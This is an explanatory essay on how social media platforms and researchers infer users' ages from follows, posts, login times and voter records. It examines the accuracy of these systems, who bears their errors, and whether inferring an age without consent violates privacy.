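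Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4, so they can probably do at least as well. The larger change is that anyone can now try to infer a stranger's age by copying their comments into a chatbot, whereas Chamberlain and colleagues needed several consumer apps, a crawler and 700 million profiles. However, the method needs text, so it reveals little about the many users who rarely post.

Meta is extending its search for more direct statements of age, such as a school grade, to Reels, live video and Facebook groups. A mention of being in seventh grade is much stronger evidence than a stretched vowel, because it points to an age of about 12 or 13. It can also mislead, though, because teachers and parents of seventh graders mention the grade too.

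### Account records and login times

Account records can indicate age even if a user posts nothing and follows nobody. Meta (2022) listed an account's creation date among the signals it used to train its adult classifier. As with the 19-year-old account, the creation date reveals much about the user's age only if it is early.

The history of an email address can also indicate its owner's age. If someone used an address 15 years ago to open an account with an electricity company, its owner is almost certainly an adult now. An address that appears only on gaming sites is weak evidence that its owner is a child, since many adults keep a separate address for games.

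Login times reflect a user's daily routine. An account that is inactive during school hours and active from half past three fits a pupil's timetable and a teacher's equally well. Activity during school holidays should help to distinguish pupils from people with regular jobs, but not from teachers. Login times are therefore most useful in combination with other signals. For example, a user who is inactive during school hours, follows Minecraft channels and has friends aged 13 is unlikely to be a teacher.

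Companies can also carry an age from one service to another. Diwanji described how Meta shares a stated birth date between a person's linked accounts. Someone who gave Facebook their true birth date at 13 and later falsely claimed to be 20 on Instagram has given Meta two conflicting dates. Meta can then tell that at least one date is false without inferring anything from behaviour.

### Collecting known ages without asking users

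All these methods except the language model must be trained on users of known age. Chamberlain and colleagues identified such users from profile descriptions, while other researchers used website audiences, electoral registers and birthday posts.

Culotta, Ravi and Cutler, in *Predicting the Demographics of Twitter Users from Website Traffic Data*, predicted users' demographics, including age, without knowing any individual user's age. The company Quantcast used cookies to track a large panel of people across the web and published the estimated age mix of each site's visitors. The researchers took 1,532 sites, found Twitter accounts for 1,066 of them, and assumed that a site's Twitter followers resembled its visitors.

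For each site, they sampled 120 followers and recorded which other accounts those people followed. If a site had two followers, and both followed account C but only one followed account D, its scores would be 1 for C and 0.5 for D. A regression then learned a weight for every account and age band:

predicted share of followers in a band = w₁ × score for account 1 + w₂ × score for account 2 + …

An account gets a large weight for ages 18 to 24 if its followers also tend to follow sites with many visitors of that age. PlayStation and the games magazine IGN had the largest weights for that band, and Fox News was at or near the top of each band from 45 up. There were more than 46,000 accounts and only about a thousand sites, so the researchers used a form of regression that sets most weights to zero and keeps the rest small. Without that restriction, the model could have fitted the known sites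 perfectly but been useless for others.

*Predicting Twitter User Demographics using Distant Supervision from Website Traffic Data* (Culotta, Ravi and Cutler, 2016) describes a later version that increased the sample to 300 followers per site and added the words in their tweets. On sites not used to train the model, the correlation between predicted and published shares was lowest for ages 35 to 44 (0.61) and highest for ages 18 to 24 (0.81).

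Those figures describe audiences, so they don't show how often the model would get one person's age right. The researchers adapted it to individuals by adding up the weights of the accounts a person follows and choosing the group with the highest total. They tested this only on traits for which they had individual labels, such as gender and ethnicity, and not on age. In those tests, ten randomly chosen follows gave about 90 per cent of the accuracy of 200. The same may well hold for age.

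Barberá obtained individual ages from public voter files. He used the locations attached to 1.1 billion tweets to identify the counties of 4.4 million American users. In 15 states, he compared the names on their profiles with those of 77 million registered voters. He accepted a match only when exactly one Twitter user and one voter in a county shared a first and last name. Where several people shared a name, he repeated the comparison by postcode. This linked 233,132 users, or 13 per cent of the Twitter users in those states, to a voter record.

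None of those people had told Twitter their age, but they had used their real names, let their phones attach a location to a tweet, and registered to vote. Combining these fairly harmless facts identified each person in an official record.

People who do all three are unusual, so Barberá also tried the follow-based model on a random sample of American users. Crowd workers judged the ages of 1,329 of them from names and profile pictures. The model correctly identified only 30 per cent of the people who looked 18 to 25, compared with 62 per cent of the matched voters in that age band. It also put far too many people in the oldest band, and only 12 per cent of those looked over 40. Errors by the crowd workers may explain some of this gap, since people choose flattering photographs. Even so, a model trained on registered voters can't be trusted to identify the ages of everyone else.

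A birthday tweet such as "I'm 16 today" gives an exact date of birth. Because the tweet is timestamped, it doesn't become outdated as an old profile description can. Barberá reports that Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths used 400 such tweets in 2012 to train a model that predicted age with 80 per cent accuracy.

The choice of labels determines which ages a model can recognise. Quantcast's youngest band was 18 to 24, and Barberá's voter files covered only adults, so models trained on either source cannot identify children. Labels from birthday posts and profile text include minors, which helps to explain why Meta relies on birthday posts.

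### Twitter's sale of age data

Platforms inferred users' ages for advertisers well before regulators pressed them to protect children. In 2016 Twitter added age to its Audience API, a paid product from its data business Gnip that showed the make-up of any audience on the service. Twitter used the birthday in a user's settings if they had entered one. Otherwise, it inferred their age from signals such as the accounts they followed and the tweets they engaged with.

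Customers received only totals for a group, which Twitter said protected individual users. In its example, Twitter estimated that 29.2 per cent of the followers of the Denver Broncos, an American football team, were aged 13 to 24, 95.27 per cent were over 18 and 24.73 per cent were over 50. A customer could work out by subtraction that nearly 5 per cent were minors.

The figures were less accurate than their two decimal places suggest. Twitter put 48.07 per cent of the followers at 21 to 34 and 53 per cent over 35, a total of more than 101 per cent, but only 87.93 per cent over 21. These cannot all be correct if each person has one age. Twitter may have counted users of uncertain age in more than one band. That would do little harm in a marketing report but would matter a great deal in a decision about one person's account.

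Twitter was already inferring ages from follows in the year Chamberlain and colleagues released their study, and it said it had checked its models against data from outside partners. The product's customers could also combine age with other traits, for example to see which television shows each age group liked.

### Meta

Meta now runs the most extensive system that a company has publicly described. One part looks for children under 13 and the other looks for teenagers aged 13 to 17 who have claimed to be adults, with different consequences for each group.

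Meta deactivates an account it believes belongs to a child under 13, and deletes it unless the owner proves their age. The evidence includes text and photos from the whole profile. Other users can also report an account as underage, and AI models now assess these reports alongside human reviewers. Meta says that in its own tests the AI review was faster and more accurate than human review alone. The company is also trying to stop suspected underage users from opening another account.

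Meta moves suspected teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict what the user sees and block messages from strangers. In the United States, Meta will also limit under-18s to two hours a day on its apps and shut them out between midnight and 6 a.m., according to Dominican Republic Post's *Meta's AI age-check goes global* (2026). Where the law bars younger teenagers from social media, Meta may close their accounts. Adults whom the system misclassifies as teenagers face the same measures.

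According to Particle News, an adult wrongly classed as a minor can appeal in the app by sending a selfie or an identity document to Yoti, a company that checks ages, to restore the adult settings. Meta offers more than one method because, as Meta (2022) acknowledged, many people, particularly the young, have no government ID. The selfie check is also an estimate, based on the face instead of behaviour, so it can be wrong too. A 19-year-old who looks 16 and has no identity document may be unable to pass either check.

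Meta also checks users who try to change their stated age from under 18 to over 18. They must show an ID or pass Yoti's face scan. Teenagers who claimed to be adults when they opened their accounts never face this check, so Meta needs to infer age as well.

Meta's post announcing that it would analyse photos appeared on 5 May 2026, but ABC News reported in September 2026 that the announcement was made the previous year. The post originally said the software looked at "height or bone structure", which Help Net Security's *Meta’s AI will scan height and bone structure to detect under-13 users* (2026) quoted at the time. Meta corrected the post on 31 July, and it now refers only to "visual cues".

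The correction says that the software learned to recognise general visual patterns that suggest a photo shows someone under age. It doesn't say that Meta changed how the software works. A model trained on pictures of children could easily come to rely on height or body proportions even if nobody designed it to, so the new wording leaves open which features the software uses. Meta says photos are especially useful for accounts with little text. In May it used photos only in some countries.

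Meta has expanded the system quickly. By May 2026 it was moving suspected teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and it then added Brazil and the 27 countries of the European Union. On 9 November it extended this worldwide. It is also applying the same technology to more Facebook users and plans something similar for Threads before the end of the year. Meta has published little about how well the system works. The May announcement came without accuracy figures, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026), and in November Meta said only that the results were encouraging.

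In Australia, Meta has started combining its own inference with an age range from Apple. *Meta Expands Instagram Teen Accounts, Uses Apple's Age Range Signal* (Hussain, 2026) explains that after a parent sets up a teenager's phone, Apple passes an age range to developers whenever the teenager downloads an app. This is much simpler than inference and probably more accurate where the parent enters the right age. But sharing the signal is optional, so it covers only some users. Meta wants laws requiring app stores to verify ages, with its own models as a backup that sends corrections to the store. An age that Instagram inferred could then affect how other apps treat the same person.

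### YouTube, TikTok and other services

YouTube relies more on what people watch than on what they post, because most of its users only watch. When its model classifies a user as under 18, Google turns off personalised advertising and turns on reminders to take a break or go to bed. YouTube also limits repeated recommendations of some kinds of video and blocks videos marked for adults. A user who disputes the classification can verify their age with an identity document, a selfie or a payment card.

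In January 2026, TikTok announced a system for identifying children under 13 in Europe from their profile information, videos and behaviour in the app. TikTok says specialist moderators review a flagged account before it is removed, a step missing from Meta's description of its own system. This should prevent some adults and older teenagers from losing their accounts by mistake, although moderators see much the same ambiguous evidence as the model. Users can appeal with a face scan, a payment card or an identity document.

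The inputs depend on the service. OpenAI, for instance, considers how and at what times of day people use ChatGPT, how old the account is, and what age the user has stated.

| Service | Main evidence | What prompts action | What happens to the account | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook, ages 13 to 17 | Text, likes, friends, login times | The model suspects a teenager with an adult birth date | Teen Account settings | Selfie or ID |
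| Instagram and Facebook, under 13 | Text, photos, reports from users | Meta's review finds that the owner is probably under 13 | Deactivation, then deletion | Proof of age |
| YouTube | Searches, viewing history, account age | The model concludes that the user is under 18 | Limits on ads, recommendations and adult videos | ID, selfie or payment card |
| TikTok in Europe | Profile, videos, behaviour | The model flags a possible under-13 and a moderator agrees | Removal | Face scan, payment card or ID |
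| Discord | Account age, payment card, types of server | The model is not confident that the user is an adult | No adult features until the user passes a check | Selfie or ID |
| ChatGPT | Patterns and times of use, account age, stated age | The model suspects a user under 18 | Teenage version of the service | Selfie or ID |

Unlike the other systems, Discord requires adults who want adult features to prove their age if its model cannot determine it. On Instagram, a user who gave an adult birth date keeps the adult settings until the model finds enough evidence that the date is false. A user who leaves few traces is therefore more likely to face a check on Discord and more likely to go unnoticed on Instagram.

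Age inference was supposed to make face scans and documents unnecessary, and most users never have to provide either. But on all these services, users whose behaviour looks young must provide one or the other to appeal and regain the access they lost.

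## How accurate inferred ages are and who bears the errors

The number of people placed in the wrong age group depends on how often a system errs, in which direction, and how many of its users are minors. Companies have published little about this. The most detailed figures come from Chamberlain and colleagues' test of their Twitter model. These figures are a decade old but complete enough to show how a classifier of that quality would perform on a real service.

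### Missed minors and misclassed adults

A system that classifies users as minors or adults, with the cutoff at 18, can make two mistakes. If it classifies a minor as an adult, the minor keeps access to whatever the age limit was meant to withhold. If it classifies an adult as a minor, the adult loses features or has to prove their age.

Researchers usually report two measures:

- Recall is the share of all minors whom the system classes as minors. With a recall of 0.68, it finds 68 of every 100 minors and misses 32.
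- Precision is the share of the users classed as minors who really are minors. With a precision of 0.76, 24 of every 100 users it classes as minors are adults.

Neither measure is enough alone. A system that classed everyone as a minor would have perfect recall but would restrict every adult on the service.

People use "false positive" for both mistakes, so a low false positive rate could mean that a system rarely classes adults as minors or that it rarely classes minors as adults. When Chamberlain and colleagues measure how well their model finds under-18s, a false positive is an adult classed as under 18. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, Meta's 2026 settlement with US states sets goals for the false positive rate, where a false positive is a minor identified as over 18.

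### The Twitter model's scores

Chamberlain and colleagues held back about a tenth of their labelled users, 41,462 people, and checked the model's answers against the labels.

| Age band | Test users | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | 651 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 12–13 | 1,731 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 14–15 | 2,678 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 16–17 | 2,036 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 18–24 | 2,670 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
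| 25–34 | 776 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 35–44 | 230 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 45–54 | 5,058 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 55–64 | 5,145 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 65 and over | 20,487 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

Overall, the method put 31% of users in the right age band. The researchers report this as a micro F1 score of 0.31, which equals accuracy here because every user gets exactly one band. Guessing at random in the proportions of the survey prior scored 0.07, so the accounts people follow do carry information about age.

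That score was easy to beat, though. Almost half the test users were 65 or over, so always giving that answer would have scored 0.49. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chamberlain and colleagues designed the model for Twitter as a whole, and its prior put only 4 per cent of users in that band.

The model did much better with three broad groups (under 18, 18 to 44, and 45 or over) than with ten bands, and its score rose to 0.86. This is partly because some small mistakes no longer count as errors. For example, mistaking a 13-year-old for a 15-year-old is an error with ten bands, but both ages fall in the under-18 group.

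The 0.86 also overstates how well the model works, because about 74 per cent of the test users were 45 or over, so always guessing "45 or over" would have scored 0.74. Most of these older users had described themselves as retired or as grandparents, and the accounts they followed were unusually distinctive. The model correctly identified 95 per cent of users aged 45 or over but only half of those aged 18 to 44. Of the users it classified as 18 to 44, just 39 per cent were in that age group.

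Chamberlain and colleagues compared this result with that of the Dutch language model, which also scored 0.86, and concluded that the two perform equally well. But the models were tested on very different groups (63 per cent of the 2,494 people in the Dutch test were 18 or under), so the equal scores are weak evidence for that conclusion.

The test also measures agreement with the labels, which can themselves be wrong. If a profile still gives a user's age from three years ago and the model's prediction matches it, the test counts that prediction as correct. Everyone in the test had also chosen to reveal an age or a life stage, and people who reveal neither may follow different accounts. Barberá's model did far worse on a random sample of users than on matched voters, which suggests that such differences can greatly affect accuracy.

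The researchers also compared the model's age totals for all 700 million accounts with the American survey. The model put more than half of Twitter users between 18 and 35, which they took as evidence that they had removed the bias of their young sample. The survey isn't an independent check, because it also supplied the model's prior.

### How many users classed as minors are minors

For under-18s, recall was 0.68 and precision was 0.76. These figures are enough to work out how often the model misclassed adults:

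- The test included 7,096 minors, and the model found 68 per cent of them, or about 4,825.
- Those 4,825 made up 76 per cent of everyone it classed as a minor, so that group had about 6,349 members.
- The other 1,524 were adults. The test included 34,366 adults, so the model misclassed about 4.4 per cent of them.

Because adults greatly outnumber minors on most services, an error rate of 4.4 per cent among adults means that many of the people classed as minors are adults. If 8 per cent of users are minors, as the paper's prior assumes, a group of 10,000 users includes 800 minors and 9,200 adults. The model finds 544 of the minors, misses 256, and wrongly classes about 408 adults as minors. Only 57 per cent of the 952 people it classes as minors are actually minors.

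Precision has fallen from 76 to 57 per cent only because minors make up 8 per cent of the users instead of 17 per cent. The model is exactly as good at recognising minors and adults as before. On a service where 30 per cent of users were minors, the same error rates would give a precision of 87 per cent. If a company reports precision without the age mix of its test group, readers can therefore learn little about what will happen to its users.

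The Dutch model shows how large this effect can be. Its precision for young users was 93 per cent and its recall 98 per cent, both well above the Twitter model's figures. Yet it misclassified about 13 per cent of the adults in its test as young, nearly three times the Twitter model's rate. Its precision was still high because the test included many young people. If only 8 per cent of users were young, its precision would drop to about 40 per cent.

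The 57 per cent figure probably overstates the Twitter model's performance, because its test group had too few adults aged 18 to 44, the adults a classifier most easily mistakes for minors. They made up only 9 per cent of the test group, compared with 60 per cent of Twitter users under the paper's prior.

The published scores give only a range for how often the model classed younger adults as minors. It put 1,838 of the 3,676 test users aged 18 to 44 in the wrong group. It wrongly put only about 1,215 people of any age in the oldest group, so it must have classed at least about 620 of these younger adults as minors. The most it can have been is 1,524, the number of adults of all ages it classed as minors. The model therefore classed between 17 and 41 per cent of adults aged 18 to 44 as minors, compared with at most 3 per cent of those aged 45 or over.

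If those rates held on Twitter, only 18 to 33 per cent of the users classed as minors would be minors. That estimate is too low, because nearly three quarters of the younger adults in the test were under 25, while most younger adults on Twitter were 25 or older. The real figure is probably below 57 per cent, but the published scores don't show how far below.

### Moving the threshold

A platform can reduce either kind of error by changing the threshold probability at which it treats a user as a minor. The invented user @williamockam had a 22 per cent chance of being under 18, so a platform would treat the account as an adult's if its threshold were 50 per cent and as a minor's if it were 20 per cent.

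Lowering the threshold finds more minors but also misclassifies more adults as minors. The table shows the approximate tradeoff for the Twitter model among 10,000 users, 800 of them minors. Only the second row comes from the published test. The other rows are illustrative and assume that the model's scores for minors and for adults follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Missed minors | Misclassed adults | Share of users classed as minors who are minors |
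|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 450 | 92 | 79% |
| As tested | 256 | 408 | 57% |
| Looser | 150 | 920 | 41% |
| Very loose | 40 | 2,750 | 22% |

Moving from the first row to the second misclassifies fewer than two additional adults for each additional minor found. Moving from the second row to the last finds another 216 minors but misclassifies more than 2,300 additional adults. No threshold eliminates both errors, and only better evidence or a better model can reduce one without increasing the other. A company that announces it is catching more children may therefore only have lowered its threshold.

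A system can also withhold an inference when its confidence is low. Google did this in Ad Settings, a page that showed users the age and gender the company had inferred about them. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues, 2018) compared these entries with what 501 survey participants said about themselves. Google often showed no inference, but those it did show were typically correct. The researchers found no significant link between the accuracy of the inferences and the user habits they tested, such as the use of privacy tools.

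An advertising business loses little by leaving a user's age unclassified, since it can show a general advert. A platform with an age limit still has to decide what that user may see. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would use the under-18 version when it could not confidently confirm a user's age. Some adults will therefore get the under-18 version. If a service instead keeps the adult settings until it has good evidence that a user is a minor, some minors will be left on those settings.

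### Users whom the evidence misleads

People close to an age limit are the hardest to classify, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old often share a school year, friends and musical tastes. Verifymy, an age-checking company in the Australian trial, inferred ages from the type of email address, registration details and login patterns. Its results for people aged 16 to 19 tended to cluster near 18, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme. Services using Verifymy typically discarded these borderline results and asked for a face scan instead.

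New accounts are a separate problem because they provide little evidence of age. The Twitter model assigns its prior, a 92 per cent chance of being an adult, to any user with no listed follows. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would miss every minor who had just joined. Lueks and colleagues warn that inference could encourage people to open a series of accounts and drop each one before the system has learned enough to infer their age.

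Shared accounts mix several people's behaviour, as when a child watches cartoons on a parent's account. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, standard models are less reliable for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, who may share devices and are often missing from the data used to build those models.

Extra data can help with new accounts, but it does little for adults with youthful interests. A 30-year-old who follows Minecraft players and watches cartoons behaves like many teenagers online, so another month of the same viewing will raise the system's confidence in its estimate without making it more accurate. Conversely, the system will probably mistake a 15-year-old who mostly follows politicians and golfers for an adult.

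A selfie check on appeal may also get young adults' ages wrong. Lueks and colleagues cite 2024 tests by NIST, the US standards institute, in which even the best face-scanning programs misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. Errors therefore harm young adults without an identity document the most.

### What the Australian trial found

The Australian government's trial of age assurance is the largest official study to cover inference. Its 2025 report on nine providers calls the method "viable and effective in a variety of use cases". The evaluators read the providers' documents and interviewed them, but did not test the inference systems hands-on or check their accuracy with real or synthetic data, so the finding is much weaker than it sounds. Any high accuracy described in the report is based on the provider's own account.

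The evaluators judged whether each kind of evidence gave a good reason to infer an age, and favoured facts that depend on a legal age requirement, such as being on the electoral roll. They treated general browsing and app preferences with caution unless other evidence supported them. One provider had rejected social media followers as too unreliable. These judgements suggest that the evidence available to most social media platforms is relatively weak.

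Even the stronger kinds of evidence can mislead. The report says that owning a credit card implies adult status in Australia, but it also notes that a 16-year-old can be an additional cardholder on someone else's account. A rule that treats every cardholder as 18 would misclassify some of those teenagers. Testing the rule on people of known age would show how many, which reviewing its logic cannot do.

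The evaluators found that most systems were designed to separate adults from children and were less reliable at distinguishing a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old. Young people have few public records or payment cards. One provider's school data placed pupils in Year 9 or 10, typically aged 14 to 16, which doesn't show whether a pupil has reached 16, the country's age limit for social media. The evaluators also found no public, ethically collected data linking behaviour to confirmed ages. Such data are especially hard to gather for children under 13, because the law and research ethics rightly protect them.

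The trial's division between methods is not entirely reliable either. According to an erratum on the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *News and Events* page, the trial's report wrongly said that the "age estimation" technology of Snapchat's owner, Snap, uses biometric information. The technology uses behavioural information, which makes it inference in the sense used here.

### Error rates of systems in use

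The clearest figure for a major service is for ChatGPT. OpenAI's system misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder in March 2026 and by Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder says about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At a 12 per cent error rate, the system would class about 12 million of them as adults. The errors mattered because OpenAI planned to let adults generate erotic content, a launch it has since postponed.

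OpenAI's system misses 12 per cent of minors and the Twitter model misses 32 per cent, but these rates alone don't show that OpenAI's system is better. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, lowering the Twitter model's threshold could also bring its miss rate down to 12 per cent, but it would then misclassify about 16 per cent of adults as minors. A fair comparison needs OpenAI's error rate for adults too. The plan to treat doubtful cases as minors would still miss any minor whom the system classifies as an adult with high confidence.

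TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version. These complaints show that the system misclassifies some adults as minors, but not how often. They also overrepresent errors affecting adults, because minors misclassified as adults have every reason to keep quiet.

Data from appeals have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that running the system helps the company learn which signals improve accuracy. An adult who proves their age supplies a reliable label, but many adults misclassed as minors may not bother, and minors misclassed as adults never appeal. To measure both kinds of error, a company would have to establish the ages of a random sample of users, including those its system had confidently classed as adults.

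Lueks and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that there were no clear data on how effective age inference is, and rated the assurance it provides as low. Ortutay reports that Meta's settlement requires regular outside audits and gives the company a year to refine its methods. Audits could provide much of the missing data if they cover adults mistaken for minors as well as minors mistaken for adults, and report results separately by age.

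ChinaTechNews' *Most social media child safety features fail* (2026) reports that an Australian study found platforms were failing at the first step of checking users' ages under the country's ban for under-16s. But platforms there may combine several methods, so we can't tell from the children who get through how often inference in particular was wrong.

### From an inferred age to a decision

Even a well-measured error rate doesn't determine what a platform should do with an inferred age. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 publications from 2020 to February 2026 on age assurance for children. It divides the process into four parts: the evidence, its evaluation, the resulting claim about age, and the decision based on that claim. Of these, researchers most often left out the decision.

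An "over 18" claim looks the same whether it comes from a passport, a typed birth date or a 78 per cent probability based on eight accounts the user follows. Whoever acts on the claim may not know how likely it is to be wrong, and a user who wants to dispute it may not know what evidence to challenge.

The same claim can also lead to decisions where mistakes do very different amounts of harm. Ma and colleagues point out that wrongly admitting a minor may give them access to a personalised feed or a regulated product, while wrongly refusing an adult may delay them for a moment or deny them a lawful purchase. A bedtime reminder does little harm to an adult misclassified as a minor, so a platform could reasonably send one on weak evidence. Deleting an account can erase years of photos and messages, so it calls for much stronger evidence. A platform should therefore not use one threshold for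 every purpose.

A platform would need to know its error rate at each age to set these thresholds sensibly. Ma and colleagues found that studies tend to report overall accuracy, although the decisions depend on a specific age limit. None of the 85 publications reports how often a system is wrong about a 15-year-old, which is the first thing a parent or regulator would ask. The reviewers suggest that researchers report errors by age band, which would be a fairly simple change.

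They consider accountability a harder problem. The publications describe platforms, age-checking companies, regulators and parents, but do not establish which of them must answer to a person who is wrongly shut out. The review found no study that examined in depth how a refusal affects the user. For now, the adult who has to find a passport and the teenager who loses an account bear most of the burden of a system's error.

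## Whether inferring an age without consent violates privacy

A wrong guess about someone's age can cost them an account, but many people would object even to a correct one. They left their age off their profile, and a company worked it out anyway. Their objection amounts to this argument:

1. The user withheld their age.
2. Inferring it gives others nearly the same knowledge as if the user had told them.
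3. Acquiring knowledge that a person has withheld requires that person's consent or another justification.
4. The user did not consent, and there was no other justification.

Therefore, inferring the age violated the user's privacy.

This is a moral argument, so it could succeed even where the law permits the inference.

### Silence and false birth dates

Someone who deletes "22" from their profile has clearly withheld their age. But Twitter didn't require users to enter personal information, so many who gave no age had probably never made a decision about it. The privacy objection still applies to them because it requires only that they did not disclose their age. Similarly, most people would say that a stranger needs a good reason to find out about a patient's illness, even if the patient has never mentioned it rather than refused to discuss it.

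The argument that inferring an age without consent violates privacy is weaker against a platform that asks for a birth date, such as Instagram, than against a marketing firm that analyses strangers. An adult who gave their true birth date has withheld nothing, and a correct inference tells the platform nothing new. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 did conceal their age, but by giving a false answer to a fair question. But Instagram has to analyse honest users' behaviour to find the dishonest ones, and honest users may reasonably object to that.

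### Whether a probability is knowledge

Someone who infers an age learns only a probability. Under the survey prior, an outsider who knows nothing about a Twitter user would put the chance that they are under 18 at 8 per cent. If the model built by Chamberlain and colleagues then classifies that user as a minor, the chance rises to at most 57 per cent. The outsider has learned a good deal, but much less than the user could have told them, so "nearly the same knowledge" is an exaggeration for that model's typical user. The phrase is more accurate for someone who follows thirty child singers, and a platform that also sees viewing history and friends' ages can presumably infer age more accurately.

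The objection that an inferred age is only a probability loses much of its force once somebody acts on the inference. Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, calls this step crossing the "prediction gap". The Twitter model gave @williamockam a 70 per cent chance of being 18 to 24, a figure that describes people who follow similar accounts. A company that then treats the account's owner as 18 to 24 has acted on one possibility as though it were a fact, so it can't defend itself by saying that it only had a probability.

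Mühlhoff suggests showing people the full set of probabilities before anyone acts on them, so that they can dispute the result. He also suggests that a system should be able to classify a person as unpredictable and make no further prediction. Discord's system leaves doubtful cases undecided, but adults must then prove their age to use adult features.

If a model wrongly classifies a 30-year-old as a teenager, it has revealed nothing true about them, so they may not have lost any privacy. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their right to privacy. Mühlhoff counts inaccurate predictions as violations because they can do just as much harm as accurate ones. Much of that harm seems closer to unfair treatment than to a loss of privacy. But an adult who has to upload a passport to correct the mistake does lose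 privacy, since the platform now has their exact date of birth, full name and photograph.

### Whether an age band is sensitive

Age is less intimate than health or sexuality, and 133,000 Twitter users volunteered theirs. An age range such as 25 to 34 reveals less than an exact age. Most people in that range would probably not care if the inference only changed which adverts they saw.

Mühlhoff argues that sensitivity depends on what a prediction does to a person, not on how embarrassing the fact is. By that test, an age band can reasonably be called harmless for a 40-year-old but not for a 12-year-old. A prediction of "under 13" is enough to close an Instagram account, and "12 to 13" lets a stranger identify which users are children. Age bands are also most informative at the ages where exposure is most dangerous, because they cover only two years for children but ten for most adults.

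### Public follows and guessing shopkeepers

Mainz challenges the argument most directly, denying that acquiring undisclosed knowledge always needs consent. Under his "Inference Principle", someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Jones is happy for Tim to know which car he drives, and Tim knows that car choice predicts how people vote. Tim can hardly help drawing a conclusion about Jones's politics, and it would be odd to say he must forget what he knows about cars. On this view, anyone may read a public follow list and infer its owner's age. Mainz accepts that an inference can leave a person with less privacy, but denies that it wrongs them.

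One reply is that inference resembles X-raying a locked safe. If the X-ray violates the owner's privacy, then working out the contents just as reliably from statistics may violate it too. Mainz answers that the X-ray is wrong because of how it obtains the information, whereas an inference starts from information that the person making it already holds legitimately. The comparison also requires the inference to be about as reliable as the X-ray, so it doesn't apply to a model that puts 31 per cent of people in the right age band.

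Mainz's principle applies only if the original information was obtained legitimately. He considers a man who asks someone for two harmless facts, knowing what they reveal together, when the other person doesn't know this and would object. The man may have obtained the facts by deception, in which case the principle doesn't protect him. Twitter encouraged people to follow accounts they liked, and by 2016 it was selling statistics that it had partly inferred from those follows. Users who didn't know this could argue that they were in much the same position as the person the man questioned.

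Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a different reply in her theory of contextual integrity. It holds that people share information in a particular setting and expect certain people to receive it for certain purposes. Sharing it further in ways that break those expectations can violate privacy, even if the information was never secret. A girl who follows a child singer expects the singer and other fans to see that, but she doesn't expect a marketing firm to combine it with her other follows and record that she is probably 14. The theory gives a less clear answer when a platform uses her follows only to choose her safety settings, because the information stays where she shared it. Users will also come to expect age inference if every large platform does it for long enough, and anyone using the theory to object will then need a reason other than broken expectations.

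A shopkeeper who guesses a customer's age before selling them beer also acts without consent, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. But the customer can see the shopkeeper looking, the guess affects one sale, and the shopkeeper probably soon forgets it. By contrast, Chamberlain and colleagues assigned ages to 700 million accounts without their owners' knowledge, and a program can store such results indefinitely.

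Stored age guesses differ from a shopkeeper's mainly because they can be searched. Anyone holding the Twitter results could produce a rough list of every 13-year-old in the country in seconds, which no shopkeeper can do. The number of guesses doesn't by itself make the practice wrong, since 700 million harmless guesses might still be harmless.

### Accepting the terms of service

Platforms can reply that users consented by accepting terms that allow the company to analyse their activity. But *Harm and Power in the Information Economy* (2024), a Cambridge University Press article on a book by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, argues that people may know what they shared but can't predict what a company will learn by combining it. Mühlhoff similarly argues that agreeing to the collection of data about one's behaviour doesn't mean agreeing to the collection of whatever that data predicts.

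Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, explain why better-written terms wouldn't solve this. A notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and one that includes them would confuse even sophisticated users. Companies also find new uses for data after collecting it, so they can't describe those uses in advance.

These points are less persuasive for age inference by a platform today. YouTube can tell users in one sentence that it estimates their age from what they watch, and it has publicly announced this. Mainz adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. But a YouTube user who knows about the model and objects to it can only stop using their account. An outside company such as Starcount has an even weaker case that users consented, because Twitter's users never agreed to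 any terms with it.

The argument is therefore strongest against an outsider who secretly infers individual ages for profit. It is weaker against a platform that discloses its model, stores little data and aims to identify children, because child protection could plausibly count as the "other justification" that the argument allows.

### How a few people's disclosures expose the rest

The 0.02 per cent of Twitter users who disclosed an age gave the researchers a way to estimate everyone else's. This undermines what we have assumed so far, that each user could protect their age by refusing consent.

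Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who agree to disclose something make the choice for the majority who didn't. Their main example is the American retailer Target, whose analysts studied what women on its baby shower registry tended to buy, then looked for the same purchases in other customers' records to identify those who were probably pregnant. Refusing to disclose something protects people less when those who do disclose it closely resemble them.

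Only a minority of Twitter users disclosed their ages, and they were not a representative sample, but the researchers could correct for that with the survey prior and estimate other users' ages. These estimates were often wrong, so calling those users "exposed" overstates what happened to many of them.

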